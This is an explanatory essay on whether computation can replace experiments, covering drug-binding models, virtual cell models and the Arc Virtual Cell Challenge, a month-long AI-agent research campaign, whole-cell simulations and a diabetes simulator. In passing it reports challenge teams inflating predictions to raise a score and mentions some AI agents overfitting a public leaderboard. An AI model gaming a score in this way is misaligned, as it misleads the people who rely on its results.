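Isomorphic Labs, a drug company spun off from Google DeepMind, announced a stronger system, IsoDDE, in February 2026. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reports that IsoDDE beat all other deep-learning methods on three public affinity benchmarks and can surpass FEP, without needing the measured crystal structure that FEP usually starts from. Pandit and colleagues confirm that its reported scores are the highest on several benchmarks, but they consider a fair comparison impossible because the company has not disclosed what is in the training data. Scientific American described the model as a major advance that leaves developers of open tools guessing how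 to match it. All the affinity results in the announcement are retrospective. Isomorphic Labs says its chemists use IsoDDE every day, so the company should eventually have the measurements for a prospective test.

### Predictions tested in the laboratory

In a test they called prospective, Passaro and colleagues used Boltz-2 to pick molecules to bind TYK2, a protein involved in immune signalling. They checked the picks with free energy simulations, but nobody made or measured the molecules. The simulations predicted binding for eight of the top ten molecules from a general library, all ten from a more specialised library, and all ten newly designed molecules. This is encouraging because the simulation method had done very well on known TYK2 molecules, but it shows only that Boltz-2 and the simulations agree.

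In *Efficient Discovery of Potent AKR1B10 Inhibitors Using Co-folding Model Boltz‑2*, Kawano, Ikari and colleagues (2026) used Boltz-2 to screen 50,240 compounds from a supplier's library for inhibitors of AKR1B10, an enzyme that many cancers produce in large amounts. From the 867 compounds that scored well, they chose a varied selection and ran laboratory tests on the 40 they could obtain. At a concentration of 10 micromolar, 28 of the 40 (70%) at least halved the enzyme's activity. Conventional computer screens commonly have hit rates of 1–10%. The most potent compound halved the enzyme's activity at 0.197 micromolar (its IC50), and the hits were structurally unlike known inhibitors.

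This is good evidence for screening, but it has two limitations. Boltz-2's training data probably included all 132 known AKR1B10 inhibitors, so the protein was not new to the model. Kawano and colleagues also tested only compounds that the model scored highly, so nobody knows how many hits a random selection from this library would have produced.

The results are much less encouraging for choosing among the hits. The researchers numbered the 40 compounds from strongest to weakest predicted binding, and the seven most potent were numbers 1, 3, 23, 24, 32, 36 and 38. Testing only the first 20 would have missed five of these, including the second best. For compound 1, Boltz-2 predicted an IC50 of about 0.02 micromolar, but the measured value was 0.72, a 36-fold difference.

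Kim and colleagues (2026) found that ranking worked better for Mac1, part of a coronavirus protein. Boltz-2's predictions correlated more strongly with measured potency than the other programs' scores did. After calibration, its average error was also lower than a simple baseline's. Calibration requires some measurements, however, so the model reduced the need for assays without removing it.

The compounds for AKR1B10 came from a catalogue, and a molecule that a chemist has to design and make will usually differ more from those in the training data.

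### Unfamiliar proteins and molecules

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of AI Methods in Drug Discovery*, compared Boltz-2's predictions with public measurements for 1,137 molecules tested on TNKS2. The correlation was 0.77, and it was similar for molecules added after the model's training data ended. Those later molecules closely resembled the earlier ones, so the result is weak evidence that Boltz-2 would do as well on unfamiliar molecules.

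The measurements were also very noisy. Different laboratories' values for the same molecule differed by as much as 5.1 kcal/mol, or more than a thousandfold in affinity. For the 271 molecules with several measurements, randomly chosen pairs of values had an average correlation of only 0.56. With that much noise, even a perfect model would have a correlation of only about 0.75 with a single measurement. Boltz-2's score of 0.77 is therefore suspiciously high, and Wan and colleagues suggest that the model may be fitting the noise. Alternatively, the measurements of these 271 molecules may have been noisier than the rest.

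Wan and colleagues also compared Boltz-2 with their own simulation method, ESMACS, on more than 38,000 molecules, most of them newly designed by computer. The correlation between the two methods' predictions was 0.45 for TNKS2 and 0.24 for a coronavirus enzyme, and close to zero among Boltz-2's top 100 molecules for each protein. They conclude that Boltz-2 cannot replace physics-based methods for ranking the best candidates. But ESMACS had a correlation of only 0.23 with the TNKS2 measurements, so it is a poor standard for judging another model. Boltz-2's own variation is better evidence for their conclusion, because its predictions for each top 100 lay within 1 kcal/mol of one another, while running it twice on the same molecule could change the prediction by up to 1.5 kcal/mol.

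Other tests suggest that these models are less accurate on new chemistry. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that such models predict structures much better when the protein and drug resemble examples in their training data. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) compared Boltz-2 with a model based only on the drug molecules in four projects. Their predictions agreed for just one protein, whose molecules had close relatives in the public database of protein structures. For the other proteins, at least one of the models must have been wrong about many molecules.

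A few measurements can greatly improve a model's binding predictions. STORM's predictions for ALPK1, a protein missing from its training data, had almost no correlation with experiment until Pandit and colleagues trained the model further on 80 measured compounds. *Affinity Fine-Tuning of Boltz-2* reports that fine-tuning on a project's own data can make Boltz-2 substantially more useful for lead optimisation. So the first few dozen assays on a new protein are probably the hardest to replace.

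### Altering the binding site

A model that has learned the physics of binding should correctly predict the effect of changes to the binding site. Mutations that make tumours resistant by altering a drug's target provide a natural test. In *Benchmarking Boltz-2 for relative kinase-inhibitor interaction patterns across conformational states*, Suenaga and Okimoto (2026) tested Boltz-2 on several such mutations and found a correlation of 0.72 between the predicted and measured changes in potency.

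Boltz-2 usually predicted the direction of a mutation's effect on drug potency correctly, but it often got the size badly wrong. In the leukaemia protein ABL1, one mutation makes the drug dasatinib about 2,100 times less potent, but Boltz-2 predicted a 63-fold loss. For ponatinib, the measured loss was fivefold and the predicted loss was threefold. A doctor would correctly conclude from either set of figures that ponatinib was the better choice. However, these drugs and mutations are among the most studied in medicine, so Boltz-2 may have learned the pattern from published measurements.

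*Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), a review, describes a less favourable test of Boltz-2. Mutating the binding site hardly affected the model's predictions, and the drug's position also made little difference, which suggests that the model interpolates between known examples. The review also gives an opposing argument. A researcher named Chen found an error in the training data that Boltz-2's predictions did not repeat, and took this as a sign that the model had learned some physics.

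Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, made chemically plausible changes to proteins and drugs and found that the predicted structures often departed from what physics would suggest. They tested structures, not affinities, and models have improved since. Free energy perturbation (FEP) still has an advantage here because it recalculates the forces whenever an atom changes. It can be wrong, but it doesn't need an earlier measurement of a similar mutation.

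### What binding does not determine

Even a perfect affinity prediction would replace only one kind of experiment. A drug taken as a pill has to dissolve, cross the gut wall and survive the liver before it reaches its target. Ross and colleagues note that free energy calculations can also estimate solubility, but absorption depends on many other things, including proteins that pump drugs back out of cells.

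Toxicity often comes from binding to the wrong protein. One of Kawano and colleagues' compounds was about 230 times as potent against AKR1B10 as against a closely related enzyme, while another was twice as potent against the related enzyme as against AKR1B10. Chemists can calculate a drug's affinity for proteins known to pose a risk, such as a potassium channel in the heart that many drugs block by accident. But a drug can also do harm through a protein that nobody thought to include in the calculations, or through a substance the liver makes from the drug.

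A drug can also reach the right protein, bind tightly and still not help the patient. BACE1, one of the proteins in Ross and colleagues' benchmark, helps produce the amyloid that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Merck's drug verubecestat blocked BACE1 and greatly reduced amyloid in patients' spinal fluid, but it did not slow patients' decline in a large trial reported in 2018.

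## Virtual cells and real cell experiments

Whether a drug helps a patient depends partly on how cells respond after it binds to its target. Biologists hope to compute this response with virtual cell models, which predict how altering a gene or adding a drug changes a cell. Most are meant to replace a single kind of experiment, Perturb-seq.

### Perturb-seq and its substitute

Perturb-seq tests hundreds or thousands of genes in one batch of cells. A typical experiment has four steps:

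1. Researchers infect the cells with viruses that carry guide molecules. Each guide leads a CRISPR protein to one gene, where the protein blocks the cell from reading it. Most cells receive one guide, so each has one gene turned down (a "knockdown").
2. A few days later, the researchers separate the cells and attach a barcode to the RNA in each one.
3. A sequencing machine counts the RNA molecules, which shows how active each of about 18,000 genes was and which guide the cell had received.
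4. The researchers compare these cells with control cells, whose guides target nothing.

Biologists usually report the result as a log fold change for each gene, where +1 means its activity doubled and −1 means it halved. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* used two such screens, with 1,092 and 1,543 knockdowns and more than 170,000 cells each. But people have about 20,000 genes, which form nearly 200 million pairs. The same knockdown can also have different effects in a neuron and a liver cell, so no laboratory could test every combination.

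A virtual cell model takes the measured gene activity of unaltered cells and the name of a gene, and predicts the cells' gene activity after that gene is knocked down. Sequencing destroys the cell, so the same cell can't be measured before and after the knockdown (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *CellRFT*). The model has to learn from separate populations of altered and unaltered cells, which also differ by chance.

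### Neural networks against simple averages

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven neural networks. Five of them (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) were foundation models, which learn general patterns of gene activity from millions of cells before they are trained for a particular task. The other two, GEARS and CPA, were built to predict the effects of perturbations.

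One test used leukaemia cells in which another group had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The networks were trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs. The baseline added the separate effects of the two genes in each pair. If gene A alone raises a third gene's activity by 1 and gene B alone raises it by 0.5, the baseline predicts a rise of 1.5 for the pair. The baseline used no data on pairs, yet every network had a substantially larger error.

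Adding the effects of two single-gene changes doesn't predict their combined effect when the genes interact, and finding such interactions is the main reason to test pairs. But the networks were no better at finding interactions than a baseline that always predicted no change from the control cells. They rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and those predictions were usually wrong.

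For genes that nobody had perturbed in the training data, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used two other baselines. The simpler one always predicted the average of the training measurements. The other was a linear model,

Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b,

where Y holds the activity of every gene after every perturbation and b is the average. G describes each responding gene with ten numbers, P describes each perturbed gene in the same way, and W is a ten-by-ten table of fitted weights that connects them. No network consistently beat either baseline. For most genes, the predictions of scGPT, scBERT and UCE did not vary with the perturbed gene.

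The same linear model consistently beat every other method when it used a P taken from perturbation experiments in a different cell line. Pretraining on millions of unaltered cells had helped only a little. The comparison covered only four datasets, but it seems fair to the networks because Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the original developers to review the code.

*Systema* (Viñas Torné and colleagues, 2025) found that simple averages performed about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets. Foundation models do better on the measures used in some later benchmarks, and the question is still open according to a review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*.

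### How a shared response inflates scores

Many knockdowns harm the cell, and harmed cells tend to react in similar ways, for instance by growing more slowly. A model can get a high score by predicting this shared reaction every time. Suppose two knockdowns have these effects on five genes:

| | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 | Gene 4 | Gene 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockdown A, measured | +2 | +2 | −2 | +1 | 0 |
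| Knockdown B, measured | +2 | +2 | −2 | 0 | +1 |
| Average of A and B | +2 | +2 | −2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| A model's prediction for A | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The average has a correlation of 0.98 with the measured effects of A and with those of B, although it contains no information about how they differ. The model correctly predicts that A affects gene 4 and not gene 5, but its correlation is only 0.97 because it underestimates the shared reaction. If the scorer first subtracts the average from both the measurements and the predictions, the average gets no credit and the model's correlation is 0.39. *Systema* was designed to score predictions on effects beyond the shared reaction.

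*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six models and three simple baselines on real data and found a similar pattern. In one test on cells from new donors, all nine methods' predictions had correlations above 0.9 with the measured response, but the overlap between the 50 most affected genes in each prediction and the 50 in the measurements was only about 35%. In another test, which used cancer cell lines less like those in the training data, the overlap fell by 21%, while the correlation fell by only 3%.

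The models were also poor at predicting the effects of new gene combinations. Among the genes that responded most strongly, they got the direction of change wrong 36% of the time if neither gene in the pair had appeared in training, and 23% of the time if both had. For new drugs, two of the nine models got the direction right about 81% of the time but predicted changes less than a third as large as the real ones. Which model was best also depended on the measure, so a biologist who chose by overall rank could easily pick the wrong one for the task.

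### Arc's Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, runs a yearly competition to test whether a model can replace a Perturb-seq experiment. The 2025 competition used 300 knockdowns in one line of human embryonic stem cells, and more than 1,200 teams took part. *PRiMeFlow* (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams received the results for 150 of the knockdowns, tested their models on another 50 through a public leaderboard, and competed for the prizes on the last 100.

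The scoring had serious flaws. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost all models did worse than the baseline on average error, one of the three measures. Since a bad result was penalized no more than a mediocre one, the leading teams ignored that measure. Teams also found they could raise another score by enlarging all their predicted changes. In *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, gmdbioinformatics reports that random data, suitably transformed, outscored the top models in some cases. The winners, from the company BioMap, said that purely AI-based methods had not consistently beaten statistical baselines on two of the measures. They gave their network simple statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in the training data. A much simpler regression model also did well, according to Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top*.

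The 2026 competition was harder and better designed. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), teams had to predict the effects of gene knockdowns in six cell lines, given only data from control cells and a list of genes. They could train on any other data, but they saw no perturbed cells from those six lines. The public leaderboard used three of the lines, and the final test used the other three.

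The final score was the average of six measures. On each, 0 meant doing no better than predicting the average response for every knockdown, and 1 meant agreeing with the measurements as well as one half of the real cells agreed with the other half. These were some of the results on the final test:

| Measure | Illumina (1st) | FlowState (2nd) | VenusCell (102nd) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching each prediction to the right knockdown | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
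| Error in average gene activity | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Error on the genes that really changed | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Ranking changed genes with the right direction | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Direction of change among genes called significant | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Overlap between predicted and real lists of changed genes | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Overall | 0.440 | 0.335 | 0.220 |

The winner was therefore much less reliable than a repeat of the experiment. It was worst at identifying which genes change, often the result biologists find most useful in a Perturb-seq experiment. Even so, 0.44 is an achievement on cells whose responses to perturbation were not in the model's training data. On the public leaderboard, 540 of the 1,458 teams scored below zero.

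The leading teams all started from real experiments, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). Of the 300 knockdowns in the test, 298 had public results from two other human cell lines. The teams took measured responses like these and adjusted them for the new cells. Illumina (2026), which makes sequencing machines, credited its result to its own Billion Cell Atlas, a collection of perturbation experiments in more than 200 cell lines. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, had cleaned and combined 222 public datasets.

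The models did not account well for how cell types differ. DeepTech深科技 reports that Arc examined the ten best models on the public leaderboard and found that their predictions for the same knockdown in different cell lines had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, while the real responses had a similarity of 0.55. Illumina's model predicted that a typical knockdown would significantly change about 500 genes, but the real number was between 22 and 44. These results fit the judgement of David Burke, an adviser to Arc, that current models add little to a direct measurement in another cell line.

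### A month of AI agents

VenusCell, which came 102nd, is the most direct test so far of whether AI agents can build a good cell model. Agents did most of the building, and the developers kept a full record of the process. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the project, which ran for 34 days in September and October 2026. The team, from the company Sapient Intelligence and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, had little experience with virtual cells.

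One agent, running on Claude Opus 5, talked with the human researcher, read the literature, repaired the software and started each search. Groups of agents, often eight at a time, did the searching by proposing changes to the cell model, writing the code and testing it. These agents mostly used DeepSeek models. They ran 4,550 experiments, at a total cost of about $7,700 for computing and AI models.

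| Day | Best official score | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.108 | Average the responses measured in related cell lines |
| 5 | 0.132 | Give more weight to lines that resemble the new one |
| 9 | 0.179 | Predict the size of a response separately from its direction |
| 16 | 0.193 | Enlarge the part of each prediction specific to its knockdown |
| 18 | 0.205 | Trust predictions more when they rest on more evidence |
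| 22 | 0.217 | Correct the ranking of genes for noise |
| 25 | 0.222 | Add new public datasets that the agents had found |
| 31 | 0.234 | Retrain on more cell lines |

The score more than doubled, but most of these changes made better use of existing measurements. The agents also tried new designs, including neural networks with up to 190 million parameters and a foundation model from Arc. None beat the existing pipeline, which adjusted measured responses with statistical methods and some neural networks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was somewhat unfair, because the agents had been tuning the existing pipeline for weeks.

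#### Building a substitute for the official score

Arc allowed only two official submissions a day, so the agents needed their own way to score most of their ideas. They set aside some public cell lines, predicted the effects of knockdowns in them as if the lines were new, and scored the predictions on Arc's six measures. The first version of this test was nearly useless because the cell lines set aside were too similar to the training data and all their knockdowns had strong effects. Its scores were three times as high as the official ones, and the correlation between the two was 0.24.

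The agent in charge then switched to the stem cells from the 2025 competition, which raised the correlation to 0.79. On day 16, however, a change that raised the official score lowered the agents' own score. The agent traced the problem to a difference in how thoroughly the laboratories had counted RNA. The stem cell data had about 54,000 counted molecules per cell, compared with 20,000 in the competition's cells, so the stem cell data were much less noisy. The agent randomly removed counts from the stem cell data until the two matched, and the correlation rose to 0.88.

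#### Where the researcher stepped in

The researcher sent 302 messages, of which 178 steered the project, typically in ten words. By far the most valuable came on day 5, when the researcher pointed out that one of the six measures had been zero in every submission. The agents had seen the zeros many times but had not treated them as a problem. Any error above a fixed limit scored zero, so the agents could not tell whether they were getting closer to that limit. They added the raw error as a separate goal, which led to the largest gain of the month, on day 9.

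Agents followed fixed rules after hearing them once, such as never submitting without permission when that rule applied. They were much worse at judging how to spend their effort. The researcher had to ask them 14 times to use idle processors, including four times after they had built a tool for that purpose. Human ideas were not always better, though. A method the researcher suggested on day 28 passed all the local tests but lowered the official score. The agents also made progress alone, combining four improvements into a new best model during 21 hours without a message.

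#### The hidden test

For the final test, Arc scored one entry from each team on three new cell lines. VenusCell's score fell only from 0.234 to 0.220, a typical drop for a strong entry. So the agents had done more than fit the public leaderboard, unlike some of the agents that designed density functionals. VenusCell finished ahead of 87% of the 807 teams.

This suggests that agents can supply much of the labour. A small team new to the subject got a respectable result for less than the price of many laboratory instruments. But no other team ran the same project without agents, so the agents' contribution is hard to measure, and Wang and colleagues were testing their own system. Progress also slowed, with each gain of 0.01 costing about $170 until day 9 and about $1,080 afterwards. Wang and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that doubling total spending would have brought the score to about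 0.27, well below FlowState's 0.335.

### Asking a language model what a cell will do

The agents in that project wrote a model of the cell, whereas *VCWorld* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) has a language model predict the cell's response itself. To predict whether a drug changes the activity of a gene in liver cancer cells, for example, VCWorld looks up the drug, its targets and the gene in biological databases. It then finds similar cases from earlier experiments, including some where the gene changed and some where it didn't. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash uses this material to reason to an answer, with an explanation that a biologist can read.

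Wei and colleagues tested VCWorld on five cancer cell lines, holding out 70% of the drugs for testing. It was right 61 to 71% of the time about whether a gene changed, and 66 to 72% of the time about the direction of change. These figures look better than those of the neural networks it was compared with, but other results in the paper cast doubt on them.

The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen gene that changed than to one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and VCWorld scored between 0.42 and 0.52. The paper's figures for random guessing on a related measure imply that 58 to 78% of the tested genes had changed. If so, a program that always answered "changed" would have been right about 68% of the time, the same as VCWorld's average accuracy. But the paper also says that unchanged genes vastly outnumber changed ones, which is hard to reconcile with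 those figures.

The comparison with other models is doubtful too. Arc's model, STATE, was right only 9% of the time on a yes-or-no question for one cell line, so reversing its answers would have made it right 91% of the time. This more likely comes from how Wei and colleagues converted its output into yes-or-no answers than from the biology. VCWorld's readable explanations could still help a biologist choose what to test, but they can be convincing even when they are wrong.

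### Bacteria simulated from their parts

A different kind of model starts from known mechanisms. In 2012 Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues at Stanford published the first simulation of a whole cell that included every gene with a known function. It modeled *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with 525 genes, compared with about 20,000 in a human cell. The program has 28 parts for processes such as copying DNA, making proteins and breaking down sugar. The parts run separately for one simulated second at a time and then exchange results, so an energy shortage in one process slows the others.

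The model needed more than 1,900 measured quantities, which the group collected from over 900 publications. Many of the measurements came from other bacteria because nobody had made them in this one. Simulating one cell division took about ten hours, roughly as long as the bacterium takes to divide. The model reproduced the cell's growth rate and chemical composition, though the group had used some of those measurements to fit it.

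The model also predicted with 79% accuracy which genes the bacterium needs to live. Again, a simple baseline does about as well. In an earlier laboratory survey, 382 of 482 protein-coding genes were essential, so answering "essential" every time would be right about 79% of the time, though the two figures cover somewhat different sets of genes. Unlike the baseline, the model also shows why a cell dies. When the simulated growth of some mutants differed from measurements, the Stanford group used the differences to work out which enzyme rates were probably wrong and confirmed several of them in the laboratory.

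More recent models simulate JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium with 493 genes that researchers made by removing almost all the genes a natural bacterium could live without. Zane Thornburg, Zaida Luthey-Schulten and colleagues at the University of Illinois have simulated its whole life cycle of about 105 minutes, including the positions of its molecules. The simulation reproduces the time the cell takes to divide, how long its RNA lasts and how many ribosomes it has. Each simulation takes days on graphics processors. Even in a genome this small, nobody knows exactly what dozens of the genes do.

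These models can simulate conditions that no experiment has covered, such as a cell with half the usual amount of an enzyme, and they show each step from cause to effect. The 2026 competition entries can't do either. But a mechanistic model needs a rate for each process. If a model of a human cell needed as many quantities per gene as the *Mycoplasma* model, it would need more than 70,000, and it would probably need far more because human cells regulate their genes in more complicated ways. AI agents could collect published rates much faster than Karr's group did, but most of the rates for a human cell have not been published, and some can't be determined from the available data.

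### Data, design or measurement

Experimental noise does not yet seem to be the main limit on virtual cells. The 2026 scoring allowed for noise by requiring a perfect score to match the measurements only as well as half of the real cells did. The best model was still less than halfway to a perfect score.

Differences between experiments are a bigger problem, because they make it harder to combine data. Mao and colleagues used several older screens of a leukaemia cell line to predict the results of another screen of the same line. Adding one dataset improved all six measures they reported, but adding another from the same earlier study made all six worse. Adjusting the data with control cells helped, but only raised the accuracy of predicting the direction of change from 57% to 61–63%.

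A model could also predict RNA perfectly and still fail to predict what matters to a patient. Turbine describes RNA measurements as only a fingerprint of a cell's internal state and recommends testing virtual cells on practical questions, such as whether a drug kills a tumour. Perturb-seq can't answer such questions because it doesn't usually measure proteins or how cells behave inside a tissue.

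Model design affects the score. FlowState and VenusCell both relied on public data, but FlowState scored about 50% higher. Part of that gap may also come from data, since FlowState had measurements from 86 kinds of cell or condition and VenusCell from fewer than 40. X-team, from the company Xaira, had a large foundation model and some private data but finished slightly behind FlowState. Illumina's atlas probably accounts for a lot of its much larger lead, although its statistical methods may also have been better.

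The evidence points to a shortage of measured responses across different kinds of cell. Data from experiments in other cell lines helped in Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' tests and in the competition, while huge collections of data from unaltered cells helped much less. Arc Institute calls data the biggest barrier and plans to run perturbation experiments on more than a billion cells. In October 2026 a group of American agencies, companies and the research organisation Biohub committed $1.8 billion in funding, existing data and computing to the problem (Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026)). Much of the money will pay for new experiments, so for now efforts to replace cell experiments are increasing demand for them.

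Better data and design together may already be improving predictions. Google DeepMind's CellGemma, released in December 2026, is a language model trained on data from 564 million cells and 15,905 perturbations in 235 cell lines. It predicts how each response differs from the average, so it doesn't get easy credit for predicting changes that many perturbations share. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model recovered 49% of the achievable signal in 32 tests, compared with 33% for the average response and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth.

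CellGemma's developers then used the model to search for ways to make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein called GPNMB, which engineered immune cells can recognise and attack. The model screened 15,000 compounds, and the developers tested some of its suggestions on real cells. Several compounds increased GPNMB and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells. The effects varied between cell lines, so the developers would still have to test a compound in each new line.

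## A diabetes simulator accepted in place of animal trials

Predictions from virtual cell models still need a final test in real cells, but in one narrow area of medicine a simulator has replaced animal trials. In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agreed that researchers could test insulin-control algorithms on simulated patients instead of animals. Researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova built the simulator by hand, but it gives an idea of what an AI-written one would have to achieve.

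### The experiment it replaced

About 9.5 million people had type 1 diabetes in 2025, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. Their bodies make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take insulin by injection or pump. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages blood vessels over the years. Too much insulin can push glucose below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and the brain may then run short of fuel.

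In an artificial pancreas, a sensor under the skin estimates glucose, an algorithm calculates an insulin dose and a pump delivers it. The sensor's readings lag behind blood glucose, and the insulin takes time to reach the blood. An algorithm that keeps adding insulin while glucose is still high can therefore cause a dangerous low a few hours later. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) shows this happening to a simulated patient with a common type of controller, which had caused the same problem in real patients. Another controller, which predicted the effect of each dose and was given meal times in advance, mostly avoided the lows.

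Researchers would normally have tried such an algorithm on animals, such as diabetic pigs, before asking to test it on people. The Virginia and Padova group asked the FDA to accept simulations instead. The agency agreed, and three months later it allowed a human trial of a new algorithm based on simulations alone.

The group skipped the animal tests, so the simulator did replace experiments, but only at the step between designing an algorithm and first trying it on people. Kovatchev and colleagues stress that it cannot replace clinical trials, because an algorithm that works on simulated patients may fail on real ones. It also could not show how often a pump would jam or whether a new insulin would cause an allergic reaction. The FDA has since accepted the simulator for some preclinical tests of glucose sensors and modified insulins, according to *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin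 Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec*.

### From a meal to a glucose reading

The model follows glucose in the blood and in slower tissues such as muscle and fat. Its main equation for the blood says that

change in glucose = release by the liver + absorption from the meal − use by the brain and red blood cells − loss in urine − net flow into muscle and fat.

Other equations supply the terms:

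- **Meal:** food turns from solid to liquid in the stomach, then passes through the gut into the blood. The stomach empties at a rate that depends on how much food is left.
- **Liver:** it releases less glucose when blood glucose is high, and also, after a delay, when insulin is high.
- **Brain, muscle and fat:** the brain uses glucose at a constant rate. Muscle and fat use more when insulin is high, but their use levels off as glucose rises.
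- **Kidneys:** they remove glucose only when it exceeds a threshold.
- **Insulin:** it moves gradually from the skin into the blood, and the body then breaks it down.

The 2008 version has 26 adjustable parameters, such as how strongly insulin acts on the liver. A later version has 13 differential equations and 36 parameters for each patient, according to *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors*. Both versions are far simpler than the whole-cell models of bacteria.

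A virtual patient is one set of values for these parameters. The simulator has 300 of them: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. In a test, the algorithm receives a glucose reading with realistic delays and errors, calculates a dose, and then receives the next reading from the simulated body. *Diabetes Technology* reports that a day of treatment takes under two seconds to simulate, so simulating a day for all 300 patients takes at most ten minutes.

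Researchers can also simulate emergencies that would be unethical to cause in a person. Kovatchev and colleagues simulated a pump jamming at full speed and emptying its 300-unit reservoir, more than six times an average adult's daily dose. Blood glucose fell from 110 to 70 mg/dL in 37.5 minutes in a virtual patient who was very sensitive to insulin, but took more than two hours to fall that far in one with low sensitivity. Alarm designers could use such figures to decide how quickly an alarm has to go off.

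### What the tracers measured

Blood glucose readings alone could not have determined all these parameters. If a person's glucose is steady, the liver might be releasing 2 milligrams per minute for each kilogram of body weight while the tissues use 2, or it might be releasing 4 while they use 4. The readings would be the same in both cases, but if a drug halved the liver's output, glucose would at first fall twice as fast in the second case.

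To separate these processes, the group used data from 204 people who had eaten a meal containing a tracer, a labelled form of glucose that instruments can distinguish from ordinary glucose. Researchers also infused two other tracers into their veins. The three tracers let the researchers estimate how fast glucose arrived from the meal, how fast the liver released it and how fast the tissues used it (Visentin, 2016, *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments*).

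The group then fitted each process separately. For example, they gave the liver equations the measured glucose and insulin, and adjusted the liver parameters until the equations reproduced the liver's estimated output. An error in the muscle parameters therefore could not cancel out an opposite error in the liver parameters. To create a virtual patient, the program draws a random set of parameters that preserves the correlations found among the 204 people.

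None of those people had diabetes. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) explain in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* that the group assumed patients with diabetes vary in the same way, and changed some of the averages, for instance by having the liver release more glucose. They made the virtual children by changing the adults' averages again, mainly to make the children more sensitive to insulin. The group compared the results with patients' insulin needs and with some glucose readings from adults and children with diabetes. But when Visentin, who worked at Padova, began his project, he thought the simulator had still not been validated against clinical trials.

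### Too few lows

In later trials of artificial pancreases, patients had far more episodes of low glucose than the simulator had predicted, according to *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014). The 2008 version did not account for insulin's effect on the tissues growing stronger when glucose falls below a certain level. The group added this effect in 2013, along with glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

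Visentin compared both versions with measurements from 24 adults who each ate dinner and breakfast on two occasions, 96 meals in all. For each meal, he gave all 100 virtual adults the same food and insulin as the real patient and chose the one whose glucose followed the patient's most closely.

| | Patients | 2013 version | 2008 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes below 70 mg/dL | 37 | 32 | 19 |
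| Episodes above 180 mg/dL | 72 | 67 | 61 |
| Average share of time below 70 mg/dL | 4.0% | 6.2% | 2.5% |
| Low readings simulated acceptably | – | 86.4% | 40.7% |
| High readings simulated acceptably | – | 99.2% | 99.5% |

A reading was acceptable if it was accurate or its error was harmless. The 2008 version simulated high glucose very well but produced only about half the lows, even though Visentin had picked the closest match for every meal. This is the worst kind of error for a safety test, because lows are the main danger of an algorithm that gives too much insulin. The 2013 version errs in the safer direction, with too much time below 70 mg/dL.

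Some of the improvement may come from calibration. Dalla Man and colleagues also lowered the virtual patients' average fasting glucose from about 140 to 120 mg/dL, the usual target in their own recent trials. Patients whose glucose starts lower are more likely to have it fall too low.

Choosing the best of 100 after the fact also makes this test easier to pass. It shows that the virtual population includes somebody who responds much as the patient did, but not that the simulator could have predicted the response. No single virtual adult could match the same patient at both dinner and breakfast. This matters less for the simulator's intended use, because a safety test needs virtual patients who cover the range of real ones, and they don't have to be paired with particular people. But Visentin's comparison included no children or adolescents.

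The human trials revealed what the simulator had missed. In the trial Visentin used, patients were in hospital, and staff took blood every 30 minutes after meals, or every 15 minutes if low blood sugar seemed imminent.

The FDA had accepted both versions only for single meals. The virtual patients' response to insulin stayed the same all day, whereas real people's sensitivity changes. A tracer study of 20 patients found seven different daily patterns. *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal* (Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues, 2018) extended the simulator to a full day. The simulator still left out physical activity, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*, although exercise can lower glucose sharply.

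### How regulators judge a model

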